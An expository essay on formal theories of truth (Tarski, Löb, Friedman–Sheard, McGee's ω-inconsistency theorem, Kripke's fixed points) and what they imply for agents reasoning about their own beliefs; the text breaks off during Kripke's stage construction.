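# Formal theories of truth and what they teach about AI systems with beliefs about their own beliefs

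## What a theory needs in order to speak of its own truth or belief

A formal theory of truth is a precise set of axioms and rules for the predicate "is true". The logician Alfred Tarski founded the subject in the 1930s. He asked what an adequate account of truth would have to prove, and showed that no consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can meet that standard for its own language. Saul Kripke's 1975 paper "Outline of a Theory of Truth" revived the subject, and logicians have since built many rival systems, each of which keeps some natural principles about truth and gives up others. Some use a stronger theory to define truth for a language from outside. Others add "true" as an undefined word and give axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) surveys this second group.

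Belief raises the same difficulty. An agent that reasons about its own beliefs needs a way to express "I believe that φ" even when φ is about what the agent believes. Designers of AI systems face this problem when a system has to rely on its own future conclusions or a successor's. Most of the obstacles come from a few short proofs about truth, which also apply to belief with small changes.

### Sentences as numbers

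A theory can express claims about sentences only if it has names for them. Kurt Gödel supplied names in 1931 by coding sentences as numbers, so that a claim about sentences becomes a claim about numbers. The usual setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

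The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a worked example. Each symbol is assigned a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the successor symbol "′" and 5 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and its code is the product of the first three primes raised to those powers, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so an expression can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, the numeral for one. Proofs are finite sequences of formulas, so they receive codes too. "The number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is then an arithmetical relation that a computer can check for any given pair, and "y is provable" means that some such x exists. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ.

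Coding makes self-reference unavoidable. By the diagonal lemma, for any property a theory can express, some sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. In symbols, for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝). The proof rests on substitution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* stresses is a mechanical operation. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n with the numeral for m.

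1. Write down the formula φ(sub(x, x)) and call its code a.
2. Put the numeral for a in place of x. The result is φ(sub(a, a)); call this sentence ψ.
3. By definition, sub(a, a) is the code of what one gets by putting a into the formula with code a. That sentence is ψ itself.
4. So ψ is equivalent to φ(⌜ψ⌝).

The sentence ψ mentions a number that is its own code, rather than literally containing itself. Banning the word "this" would not remove such sentences, since any theory that can describe substitution already has them.

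### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The best-known self-referential sentence is the liar, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are also as it describes, so it is true. Tarski turned this puzzle into a theorem. He required an account of truth to prove every instance of the T-schema, T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ, where T is the truth predicate. One instance is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If a theory that extends arithmetic proves every instance, including those in which φ contains T, then it is inconsistent. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) takes three lines.

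1. λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝ (diagonal lemma, applied to "x is not true")
2. T⌜λ⌝ ↔ λ (T-schema, applied to λ)
3. T⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝ (from 1 and 2)

Line 3 is a contradiction. Intuitionistic logic, which does without the law that every sentence or its negation holds, does not block it.

Tarski's own remedy was a hierarchy of languages. Each level has a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of lower levels, so nobody can form a liar sentence. But the hierarchy also rules out ordinary statements that are harmless in most circumstances. In an example of Kripke's, Nixon asserts that everything Jones has said about Watergate is true, while Jones asserts that most of what Nixon has said about Watergate is false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Logicians call a truth or probability predicate type-free if it applies to sentences that contain that same predicate.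 Most work since Kripke has aimed at type-free systems.

Vann McGee showed in 1992 that keeping the T-schema and deleting only the instances that cause trouble cannot work as stated. There are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances, and the proposal gives no way to choose among them. Moreover, for any sentence φ that the theory does not refute, adding a single instance can make the theory prove φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to "γ is true if and only if φ", and adding the T-schema instance for γ leaves the theory consistent but able to prove φ.

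A more principled restriction allows the schema only for sentences in which T occurs positively, meaning under an even number of negations. This excludes the liar sentence, which negates T once. The resulting theory is consistent and type-free, but it cannot prove some general laws about truth.

### Factivity against necessitation

Tarski's contradiction uses both directions of the T-schema, and a cautious theorist might keep one direction and weaken the other. Factivity is the axiom that if φ is true, then φ. Necessitation is the rule that once φ is proved, one may infer that φ is true. The rule is much weaker than the implication from φ to T⌜φ⌝, because it applies only to finished proofs and never to assumptions. David Kaplan and Richard Montague found in the early 1960s that the weaker pair is still too much. Their argument, in a form close to the one in Halbach and Rossi's *Syntax, Truth,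 Paradox* (2024), runs:

1. λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝ (diagonal lemma)
2. T⌜λ⌝ → λ (factivity)
3. T⌜λ⌝ → ¬λ (from 1)
4. ¬T⌜λ⌝ (from 2 and 3)
5. λ (from 1 and 4)
6. T⌜λ⌝ (necessitation, applied to 5)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The argument does not depend on T meaning "true". If T means "known", λ becomes "this sentence is not known", which one proves and thereby comes to know. Montague's published version assumes less than full necessitation. It assumes only that the theorems of arithmetic and the factivity axiom are knowable, and that knowability carries over to logical consequences, since the proof of λ uses nothing else. Defining knowledge as justified true belief does not avoid the contradiction, because factivity then holds by definition, and the same six-line argument works if a proof always justifies belief.

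*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) divides type-free truth theories roughly into two families. Those modelled on the system of Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard (FS) keep necessitation and reject factivity. Those modelled on the Kripke–Feferman system (KF), Solomon Feferman's axioms for Kripke's construction, reject necessitation. Oddly, KF therefore proves that the liar sentence either holds or does not, but does not prove that this disjunction is true.

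### Four properties

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so consistency is a minimum requirement. Halbach and Rossi warn that it is not enough, since a consistent theory may still make "true" apply to every sentence, settle a question it should leave open, or rule out the ordinary numbers.

The last of these failures, ω-inconsistency, occurs when a theory proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, for some formula φ, but also proves that φ fails for some number. A consistent theory can have this defect, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides an example. The theorem, as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, adding the axiom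 "PA is inconsistent" to it produces no contradiction. Now let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". No such proof exists, so the extended theory can prove φ(n) for each particular number by checking it. But the new axiom amounts to the claim that some number does code such a proof, so the theory also proves that φ fails for some number. This does not lead to a contradiction because any single proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the instances.

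The standard model contains only the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. An ω-inconsistent theory cannot be true of it. Such a theory holds only in structures with additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in the example one of these serves as the missing proof. In a theory of truth, numbers code sentences, so the additional numbers introduce "sentences" of infinite length that the theory was not meant to describe.

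Compositionality means that the parts of a complex sentence determine whether it is true. A negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, a conjunction when both conjuncts are, and "for all x, φ(x)" when every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is true. Tarski already saw that the instances of the T-schema do not prove these general laws. Even for sentences that do not mention truth, where the schema is safe, it does not prove that for every such sentence, either it or its negation is true. This is because a proof uses only finitely many instances, and the statement covers infinitely many sentences. Compositional axioms do prove it. If one adds them to PA for arithmetical sentences and allows induction over formulas that contain T, one can prove that every theorem of PA is true, because the axioms are true and each step of inference preserves truth. One can then prove that PA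 is consistent. A truth predicate thus lets a reasoner endorse a whole theory in one sentence, which no finite list of separate endorsements can do.

Naive reflection for truth is the T-schema, the unrestricted rule that a sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is true. The liar paradox refutes this rule. The counterpart for credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to sentences, is that the agent gives credence 1 to every fact about its own credences. If its credence in φ is below 0.7, for instance, it is certain that this credence is below 0.7. This rule leads to a similar paradox. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent's credence in δ is below 1". If the credence is below 1, the agent is certain of that fact and hence of δ, so the credence is 1. If the credence is 1, the agent is certain of that and hence that δ is false, so the credence is 0. Both cases end in contradiction,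 so no credence in δ satisfies the rule.

### Löb's theorem

The proof that all theorems of PA are true needed a truth predicate that PA lacks. Martin Löb's theorem explains why PA could not have managed alone. It states that if a theory proves "if φ is provable here, then φ", it already proves φ. The provability predicate, written □, has to satisfy three conditions:

- whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves □φ;
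- it proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ;
- it proves □φ → □□φ.

The theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) are true of the natural numbers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in PA, then φ") only when it already proves φ.

One short proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a theory S proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that S does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that S together with ¬φ is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that S proves φ.

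A theory cannot prove in advance that whatever it proves will be true. A reasoner that wants to commit itself now to whatever its proof search will return tomorrow needs "if I prove φ, then φ" for sentences it has not settled, but it can prove that conditional only if it can also prove φ. A stronger theory can prove these conditionals for a weaker one, but trust in the stronger theory then needs its own justification. The same limit underlies the Löbian obstacle for agents that approve a successor only on the basis of a proof. It also applies to belief. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that if an agent's beliefs satisfy Löb's three conditions, and the agent also believes every sentence of the form "if I believe φ, then φ", then it believes everything.

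No sound theory of this kind can prove its own soundness, but one can still require it to be consistent with the statement that all its theorems are true. In *Minimising disquotational truth*, Brocci and Leigh (2026) adopt this weaker requirement from earlier work and report that FS and KF both fail it. Adding the statement to FS lets one infer a generalisation from all its instances, which turns the theory's ω-inconsistency into a contradiction. Adding it to KF forces classical logic onto a truth predicate designed to have gaps, and some versions of KF then become inconsistent. The theory of positive T-sentences meets the requirement. This standard is stricter than consistency alone, and more useful to anyone who plans to rely on a theory, because relying on a theory comes very close to adding the statement that all its theorems are true.

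### Leitgeb's eight requirements

Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, listed what one would want from a theory of truth if no paradox stood in the way:

- (a) A predicate expresses truth, and a theory of syntax is available for it to work on.
- (b) Added to a mathematical or empirical theory, the theory of truth proves that theory true.
- (c) The predicate has no type restrictions.
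- (d) Every instance of the T-schema is derivable.
- (e) Truth is compositional.
- (f) The theory allows standard interpretations.
- (g) The logic inside the truth predicate is the same as the logic outside it.
- (h) The logic outside is classical.

A theory could avoid (a) by treating "it is true that" as an operator attached directly to sentences, like "not". In simple logics of this sort, the diagonal lemma has no counterpart and the paradoxes do not arise. But we could not then generalise over sentences, or say that Caesar's last sentence was true without knowing what it was. Requirement (g) rules out theories such as KF, in which a law of logic holds but the statement that the law is true fails. Leitgeb defends (h) on the grounds that classical logic serves mathematics and most of science, so adjusting the principles for one word, "true", is less disruptive than changing the meaning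 of "not" and "or".

The liar paradox shows that (a), (b), (c), (d) and (h) are jointly inconsistent. Tarski gave up (c). Leitgeb, persuaded by Kripke's objections to Tarski's hierarchy, keeps (a) to (c), so he must give up either the T-schema (d) or classical logic (h). Giving up the T-schema does not make all the remaining requirements compatible, because McGee proved in 1985 that a compositional theory of truth (e) whose inner and outer logic are both classical (g, h) has no standard interpretation (f). A theorist who keeps (h) must therefore drop (d) and one of (e), (f) and (g), and there are examples of theories that make each choice.

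| Given up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Tarski's hierarchy | No truth predicate applies to sentences that contain it |
| (d) and (g) | Kripke's construction in its main version; KF | Classical logic outside, a logic with truth-value gaps inside |
| (d) and (f) | FS | Consistent, but no standard model |
| (d) and (e) | Kripke's construction with supervaluations | "L or not L" is true for the liar L, though neither half is |
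| (h) | Hartry Field's theory | Full T-schema, stated with a new, weaker "if and only if" |

The last row carries a doubt, since Leitgeb left open whether truth in Field's theory is compositional for the new conditional.

Requirement (f) is also open to reinterpretation. *Development Processes* (2025) defends FS with a model in which truth is dynamic. The ordinary numbers stay the same at every stage, and only the set of true sentences changes. The truth predicate therefore has no fixed extension, and not everyone will recognise such a predicate as truth.

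The 2013 blog post *Desiderata for theories of truth* observes that no single subset of the list is best and that the choice depends on what the theory is for. It also reports a quite different list, by the philosopher Leon Horsten, for truth in the study of mathematical proof. Among other things, he asks that adding a truth predicate rule out no model of the original theory and make some proofs much shorter. The priorities will differ again for an agent that has to act on its own later conclusions, and (f) matters more there than it may seem to a logician who only wants correct arithmetic.

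### Coherent credences and "has probability 1"

Coherence is the usual standard for graded belief. A complete theory contains, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation, so it fully describes one way things could be. Credences are coherent if there is a probability distribution over complete consistent theories such that the credence in each sentence φ is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. The credence in ¬φ is then 1 minus the credence in φ, and the credence in "φ or ψ" is the sum of the two credences minus the credence in "φ and ψ". If all the theories include the axioms of arithmetic, coherence is a demanding ideal, because it requires credence 1 in every theorem of arithmetic, including those nobody has proved yet.

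Coherence implies finite additivity: if finitely many claims exclude one another, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinitely many claims. A lottery with one ticket for each natural number and no favourites illustrates the difference. Under finite additivity, every ticket can have probability 0 even though some ticket is certain to win. Countable additivity rules this out, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0. For sentences about numbers, Cieśliński and colleagues state the countable rule as an axiom: the probability of "some number is φ" is the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)" as n grows.

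Coherent credences can violate countable additivity. For example, an agent might give credence 1 to every sentence of a complete theory that contains PA and the sentence "PA is inconsistent". It then gives credence 0 to each particular number being the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but credence 1 to some number being such a code. Countable additivity is therefore roughly the counterpart for credences of ω-consistency for theories, since it prevents an agent from being certain of every instance of a law and also certain that the law fails.

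"Has probability 1" behaves like "is true" in several ways. Theorems have probability 1, which is necessitation. If φ → ψ and φ both have probability 1, so does ψ. A conjunction has probability 1 exactly when both conjuncts do, and a sentence and its negation never both have it. But the two predicates differ on negation and disjunction. If an agent gives credence ½ to a coin's having landed heads, neither "heads" nor "not heads" has probability 1, although their disjunction does. Similarly, in Kripke's construction with supervaluations, neither the liar nor its negation is true, although their disjunction is. If probability is only finitely additive, the predicates also differ on "all", because every instance of a generalisation may have probability 1 when the generalisation does not.

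Truth and probability differ most deeply over factivity. Factivity seems beyond question for truth, but an agent can be certain of something false. The only principle in the literature that would restore factivity for probability is regularity, which says that only necessary truths receive probability 1. Most philosophers reject regularity because an agent may reasonably be certain of a plain observation that could have turned out otherwise. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore keep necessitation and drop factivity in their theories of probability, as FS does for truth. This blocks the Kaplan–Montague argument at its second line. They also reject the inference from a proof that φ has probability 1 to φ itself, although FS allows the corresponding inference for truth.

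## Friedman and Sheard's theory: compositional truth without ω-consistency

In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard classified combinations of natural principles about type-free truth as consistent or inconsistent. One of the consistent combinations, FS, keeps classical logic both inside and outside the truth predicate and makes truth compositional for every sentence, including sentences about truth. But FS is ω-inconsistent, by a theorem Vann McGee published in 1985. Logicians still disagree about how much this inconsistency matters.

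### Axioms and rules

The usual axioms come from Halbach (1994), who proved in *A System of Complete and Consistent Truth* that they are equivalent to Friedman and Sheard's own. FS starts from PA, allows induction over formulas that contain T, and adds these axioms, where A and B may be any sentences of the language:

- An atomic sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when it is correct.
- ¬A is true exactly when A is not true.
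- "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
- "For all x, A(x)" is true exactly when every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is true, and "for some x, A(x)" exactly when at least one instance is.

None of these axioms covers sentences of the form "A is true". FS has two rules for these. Necessitation lets us infer Tφ (short for T⌜φ⌝) from a proof of φ, and co-necessitation lets us infer φ from a proof of Tφ.

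The two rules can't be replaced by the obvious, neater axiom that TTA holds exactly when TA does, because the liar sentence λ would then produce a contradiction. Necessitation and the compositional axioms turn λ ↔ ¬Tλ into Tλ ↔ ¬TTλ, and the proposed axiom would turn that into Tλ ↔ ¬Tλ.

The liar sentence λ does not produce a contradiction in FS, because FS has necessitation and co-necessitation only as rules. If FS proved λ, necessitation would give Tλ, while λ gives ¬Tλ. If FS proved ¬λ, then Tλ would follow, and co-necessitation would give λ. Since FS is consistent, it proves neither. It does prove that exactly one of λ and ¬λ is true, but not which one.

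### The revision rule

FS is consistent because of a way of recomputing truth that Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger introduced in 1982. Start with the ordinary numbers and any set S₀ of sentences, as a first guess at which sentences are true. Evaluate every sentence on that guess, so that Tφ holds if φ is in S₀. The sentences that hold make up S₁. Evaluate everything again using S₁, and continue:

Sₙ₊₁ = {φ : φ holds in the standard model when T applies to exactly the members of Sₙ}

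If S₀ is empty, the first four stages look like this.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| T(0 = 0) | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| TT(0 = 0) | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| the liar λ | holds | fails | holds | fails |

The liar alternates forever, while the harmless sentences settle one after another. Halbach used such stages to approximate FS, and Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, give a compact version of the argument. For n of at least 1, let FSₙ be the theory that allows at most n − 1 uses of each rule. They prove that FSₙ holds at stage n, whatever the starting guess:

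1. The compositional axioms hold from stage 1 on. S₁ contains everything that holds in one classical model, and there a negation holds exactly when the negated sentence fails, and so on. The quantifier axioms hold too, because every ordinary number has a numeral.
2. Whatever holds at stage n from every starting guess also holds at stage n + 1, because stage n + 1 of a sequence is stage n of the sequence that starts from S₁.
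3. If φ holds at stage n from every guess, then φ is in Sₙ₊₁, so Tφ holds at stage n + 1. Each use of necessitation therefore costs at most one stage.
4. If Tφ holds at stage n + 1 from every guess, then φ held at stage n from every guess, and by step 2 it still holds at stage n + 1. This covers co-necessitation.

A proof in FS is finite, so it uses the rules only finitely often, and its conclusion holds from some finite stage on. FS therefore cannot prove 0 = 1. It also proves no false sentence of arithmetic, because the numbers stay the same at every stage and revision changes only the set of truths.

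No single stage satisfies the whole theory, however. FS proves 0 = 0 with any number of T's in front, but if S₀ is empty, the sentence with n + 1 T's is false at stage n. A different S₀ can avoid this failure, but McGee's theorem implies that no set of sentences can interpret T over the ordinary numbers so that everything FS proves is true.

Gupta and Nuel Belnap continued the process beyond the finite stages. At each limit, sentences that have settled keep their status. In one version of the theory, a sentence is assertible if, from some point on, it is false at only finitely many stages after each limit. Everything FS proves is assertible in this sense, and the resulting theory is also ω-inconsistent.

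### How much arithmetic FS proves

FS proves that all theorems of PA are true, and hence that PA is consistent. With one use of necessitation, FS also proves that the compositional axioms are true, so the same argument shows that FS₁ is consistent, and so on up the series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FS is exactly as strong as Tarski's hierarchy with a truth predicate for every finite level. It does not reach the transfinite levels, many of which KF recovers.

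Halbach compared FS with the hierarchy stage by stage. Theorems of the hierarchy with n truth predicates translate into theorems of FSₙ, and theorems of FSₙ translate into theorems of the hierarchy with 2n. The strength of FS depends on induction over formulas that contain T. With induction restricted to arithmetical formulas, FS proves no arithmetic that PA does not. Sheard showed in 2001, however, that dropping either rule alone leaves the strength of FS unchanged.

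### McGee's theorem

Vann McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) extends the line of results that began with Tarski's. Its assumptions are weaker than the axioms of FS. The theory needs a little arithmetic, necessitation and three principles:

- *Consistency*: if ¬φ is true, then φ is not.
- *Distribution*: if φ → ψ and φ are true, so is ψ.
- *Generalisation*: if every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is true, then "for all x, φ(x)" is true.

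The proof uses a strengthened notion of truth. Let Tⁿφ be φ with n T's in front, so that T⁰φ is φ. A computable function takes n and the code of φ to the code of Tⁿφ, so the theory can quantify over n. Tωφ is then the sentence "for every n, Tⁿφ is true", which means that φ is true, that it is true that φ is true, and so on.

The argument relies mainly on the fact that if Tωφ holds, then Tωφ is itself true. Suppose that Tφ, TTφ, TTTφ and so on all hold. TTφ means that Tφ is true, TTTφ means that TTφ is true, and so on, so every sentence in the list is true. These sentences are the instances of the general statement Tωφ, so by generalisation Tωφ is true as well.

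The diagonal lemma now supplies a sentence γ that amounts to "at some point, adding 'it is true that' to this sentence gives something untrue". In the form that Stern (2018) gives it in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, the proof runs:

1. γ ↔ ¬Tωγ (diagonal lemma)
2. Tγ ↔ T¬Tωγ (necessitation and distribution, applied to 1)
3. Tγ → ¬TTωγ (from 2 by consistency)
4. Tγ → ¬Tωγ (from 3, because Tωγ implies TTωγ)
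5. Tωγ → Tγ (definition of Tω)
6. ¬Tωγ (from 4 and 5)
7. γ (from 1 and 6)

Applying necessitation to line 7 gives Tγ, and repeating it gives TTγ, TTTγ, and so on. These are all the instances of Tωγ, but line 6 is its negation, so the theory is ω-inconsistent.

Barrio (2011), in *Teorías de la verdad sin modelos estándar*, counts the uses of necessitation. FS₂ already proves γ, FS₃ proves Tγ, FS₄ proves TTγ, and each further application of T requires the next theory in the series. This explains why the theorem is compatible with the revision stages. At each late enough finite stage, line 6 holds, so Tⁿγ fails for some n, but the least such n grows as the stages go on. In a model of the whole of FS, the failure can occur only at a non-standard n.

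### The role of the quantifier axiom

FS's ω-inconsistency comes from generalisation, which is half of its axiom for "all". Suppose we drop generalisation and the matching half of the axiom for "some" (if "for some x, φ(x)" is true, then so is an instance), and keep the other axioms, with necessitation as the only rule. This smaller theory is consistent because FS is. If S is any complete consistent extension of it, and T applies to exactly the members of S, then the axioms for "not", "and" and "or" hold over the ordinary numbers, because a complete consistent theory contains ¬A exactly when it does not contain A, and similarly for "and" and "or". Necessitation also holds, since S contains every theorem. Co-necessitation need not be added, because if the theory proves Tφ, then φ belongs to every such S and is therefore already a theorem. Everything in FS except generalisation and its counterpart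 for "some" therefore has a standard model.

The drawback is that S may contain φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on together with the denial of "for all x, φ(x)", just as coherent credences may violate countable additivity. So one must choose between a theory that is true of the ordinary numbers and an axiom that rules out such sets of "truths".

The axiom corresponds to the Barcan formula in modal logic: if each thing necessarily has a property, then necessarily everything has it. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, points out that McGee's assumptions are essentially the standard logic of obligation with this formula added, except that "obligatory" is a predicate of sentences. The proof uses nothing specific to truth, so it also applies to a reasoner that believes whatever it proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, never believes both a sentence and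 its negation, and believes a generalisation whenever it believes every instance. An account of such a reasoner cannot be true of the ordinary numbers if it includes all four principles among the reasoner's beliefs.

### The same result from Löb's theorem

Stern gives a second proof, and notes that Hannes Leitgeb had made essentially the same point in 2001. This proof adds the ω-rule, which lets one infer "for all x, φ(x)" from proofs of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No one could carry out a proof with infinitely many premises, but the rule is a convenient test. A single use of it turns the ω-inconsistency in McGee's first proof into a plain contradiction.

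With the ω-rule, Tω satisfies the three conditions that Löb's theorem requires of a provability predicate:

- If the theory proves φ, repeated necessitation gives Tφ, TTφ and so on, and the ω-rule collects them into Tωφ.
- Distribution for T carries over to Tω in the same way.
- Tωφ implies TTωφ, as shown above. Applying necessitation and distribution to that implication gives TTTωφ as well, and so on, and the ω-rule collects these results into TωTωφ.

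So Löb's theorem holds for Tω, which means that if the theory proves Tωφ → φ, it proves φ. Let φ be the sentence 0 = 1. By the consistency principle, 0 = 1 is not true, so Tω(0 = 1) is false, since it requires 0 = 1 to be true under every number of T's. The theory therefore proves Tω(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

Seen this way, McGee's theorem is a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Truth in FS looks very different from provability because it decides every sentence and provably never contradicts itself. But truth iterated through all the finite levels obeys the laws of provability, and a consistent theory cannot prove that a notion obeying those laws is free of contradiction. Stern also observes that the other assumptions can be ω-consistent if one drops the consistency principle. A trivial example is a predicate that applies to every sentence. It is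 useless as a theory of truth, but it confirms that the limit concerns provable consistency, as in Gödel's case.

The same 2001 paper, Leitgeb's *Theories of truth which have no standard models*, identifies one pattern behind all the ω-inconsistency results then known. Leitgeb derives the result for FS from Albert Visser's theorem about an infinitely descending hierarchy of truth predicates, and he shows that McGee's argument parallels Stephen Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each saying that all later ones are untrue. He also adds a new case that uses generalisation but not the consistency principle. Necessitation, co-necessitation, distribution and generalisation are ω-inconsistent together with the harmless-looking principle that TTφ implies Tφ.

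### Is ω-inconsistency tolerable?

Because FS is ω-inconsistent, it has only non-standard models. Barrio grants that PA has such models too, but PA also has the standard one. He objects that adding a truth predicate should not change what a theory is about. "Every number plus 0 is itself" should be true because of facts about the ordinary numbers, but every model of FS contains other elements as well.

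Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, apply the point to sentences. In every model of FS, "Tⁿγ is true" fails for some non-standard number n, so by the negation axiom the negation of Tⁿγ is true. But this "sentence" has infinitely many T's. So in every model, both "is a sentence" and "is true" apply to things that are not sentences. They think FS's extra arithmetic does not make up for this. FS proves that PA is consistent, which rules out some of PA's non-standard models, but FS also rules out the standard model.

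Defenders of FS reply that its arithmetic is entirely correct. Sheard sees no significant obstacle to using such theories, and Leon Horsten appeals to the correct arithmetic to argue that FS only appears unsound. FS has also been useful as a base for other theories. Stern's *Modality and Axiomatic Theories of Truth I* (2014) builds a theory of necessity on it. The paper replaces factivity for necessity, which leads to Montague's paradox, with the axiom "whatever is necessary is true", and the resulting theory is consistent because FS is. A type-free theory of probability can also interpret FS.

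Volker Halbach and Horsten offer two further defences. One is that mathematicians accept set theory without being able to prove that it has any model. Barrio answers that mathematicians have not proved that set theory has a model, but they have proved that FS lacks its intended one. His answer seems right, since nobody has shown that the intended interpretation of set theory is impossible.

The other defence is that the trouble affects only self-referential sentences such as γ, about which we have few intuitions. Barrio and Da Re counter that FS also refutes "all theorems of FS are true", a statement that anyone who accepts FS would want to accept. FS proves γ, and it can also prove that every Tⁿγ is a theorem, by necessitation. If all theorems were true, Tωγ would follow, but FS proves ¬Tωγ. So although FS proves of each of its theorems that it is true, anyone who accepts FS must also accept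 that it is unsound, because "not all theorems of FS are true" is itself a theorem.

This is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to rely on a theory rather than just use its arithmetic. Correct arithmetic doesn't answer it, because the false theorem is about truth. A reasoner whose beliefs followed FS could endorse any conclusion it had proved, but it would believe that some of its future conclusions would be false.

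Shunsuke Yatabe has defended ω-inconsistency on different grounds. He argues that ω-inconsistent truth theories have co-induction built in. Computer scientists use co-induction to define endless processes by specifying how each step leads to the next, without a starting case. Barrio and Da Re reply that KF and Field's theory also allow co-inductive definitions and still have standard models.

The case against FS becomes simpler in second-order arithmetic, which can quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers. If "all sets" means every set of numbers, then every model of second-order PA has the same structure as the ordinary numbers, as Richard Dedekind proved in the nineteenth century. FS can hold only in non-standard models, so its second-order version has no model. Barrio and Picollo use the same argument from revision stages to show that this version is still consistent and arithmetically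 correct. A consistent theory can lack a model here because no proof system captures everything that follows in second-order logic. They conclude that the theory is about nothing. A defender can refuse the second-order reading, though Barrio points out that many valid mathematical inferences have no first-order counterpart. The second-order result adds no new defect to FS, but it rules out the unintended models that had made its ω-inconsistency look harmless.

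As Barrio and Da Re note, ω-inconsistency excludes a standard model only when the theory is consistent. Fjellstad describes an inconsistent theory that keeps the standard model. In this theory, each sentence has the value 1, ½ or 0, and a sentence is valid if it never has the value 0. Both Tωγ and its negation always have the value ½, so both are valid over the ordinary numbers. The liar and its negation are both valid for the same reason, and the theory avoids making every sentence valid only because its inferences can't always be chained together.

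Barrio proposes keeping the series FS₀, FS₁, FS₂ and so on without ever taking their union. Each member has a standard model, and each one's theorems are provably true in the next. Stopping at any particular member would be arbitrary, so one has to think of the series as open-ended. This avoids ω-inconsistency by returning to something like Tarski's levels, except that the levels limit how often one may use the rules rather than which sentences T applies to. It also means that no theory in the series proves all of its own theorems true.

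FS is consistent and fully compositional, but it is ω-inconsistent. In place of naive reflection it has only necessitation and co-necessitation.

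## Kripke's fixed points: a truth predicate with gaps

FS keeps classical logic everywhere, but it has no model in which the numbers are the ordinary ones. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) keeps the ordinary numbers and gives up classical logic instead. Its truth predicate is type-free, but some sentences, including the liar, are neither true nor false.

Kripke imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who already speaks the rest of the language. The learner is told only to call a sentence true when they would assert it, and to deny that it is true when they would deny it. The learner can immediately call "snow is white" true. If a newspaper has printed that sentence, the learner can then assert "some sentence in that newspaper is true", and then call this second sentence true. More and more sentences about truth get a truth value this way, though nothing guarantees that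 all of them will.

### The construction

The formal version adds T to arithmetic and attaches two sets to it: the sentences of which T is true, and the sentences of which T is false. If φ is in neither set, Tφ has no truth value. Complex sentences follow the "strong" three-valued rules of the logician Stephen Kleene:

- ¬A is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if both are true, and false if at least one is false.
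- "A or B" is true if at least one is true, and false if both are false.
- "For all x, A(x)" is true if every instance is true, and false if at least one instance is false.
- In every other case the sentence has no value.

So "0 = 0 or λ" is true even if the liar sentence λ has no value. Kripke stresses that lacking a value is not a third truth value, just as an undefined result in arithmetic is not an extra number.

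The construction then runs in stages:

1. At stage 0 both sets are empty. Sentences of arithmetic get their usual values, and Tφ has no value for any φ.
2. At stage 1, T is true of whatever was true at stage 0 and false of whatever was false. More sentences now have values, and stage 2 uses these in the same way.
3. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where T is true of every sentence that was true at some finite stage and false of every sentence that was false at one. Step 2 then resumes.
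4. The process ends when a stage gives no new sentence a value.

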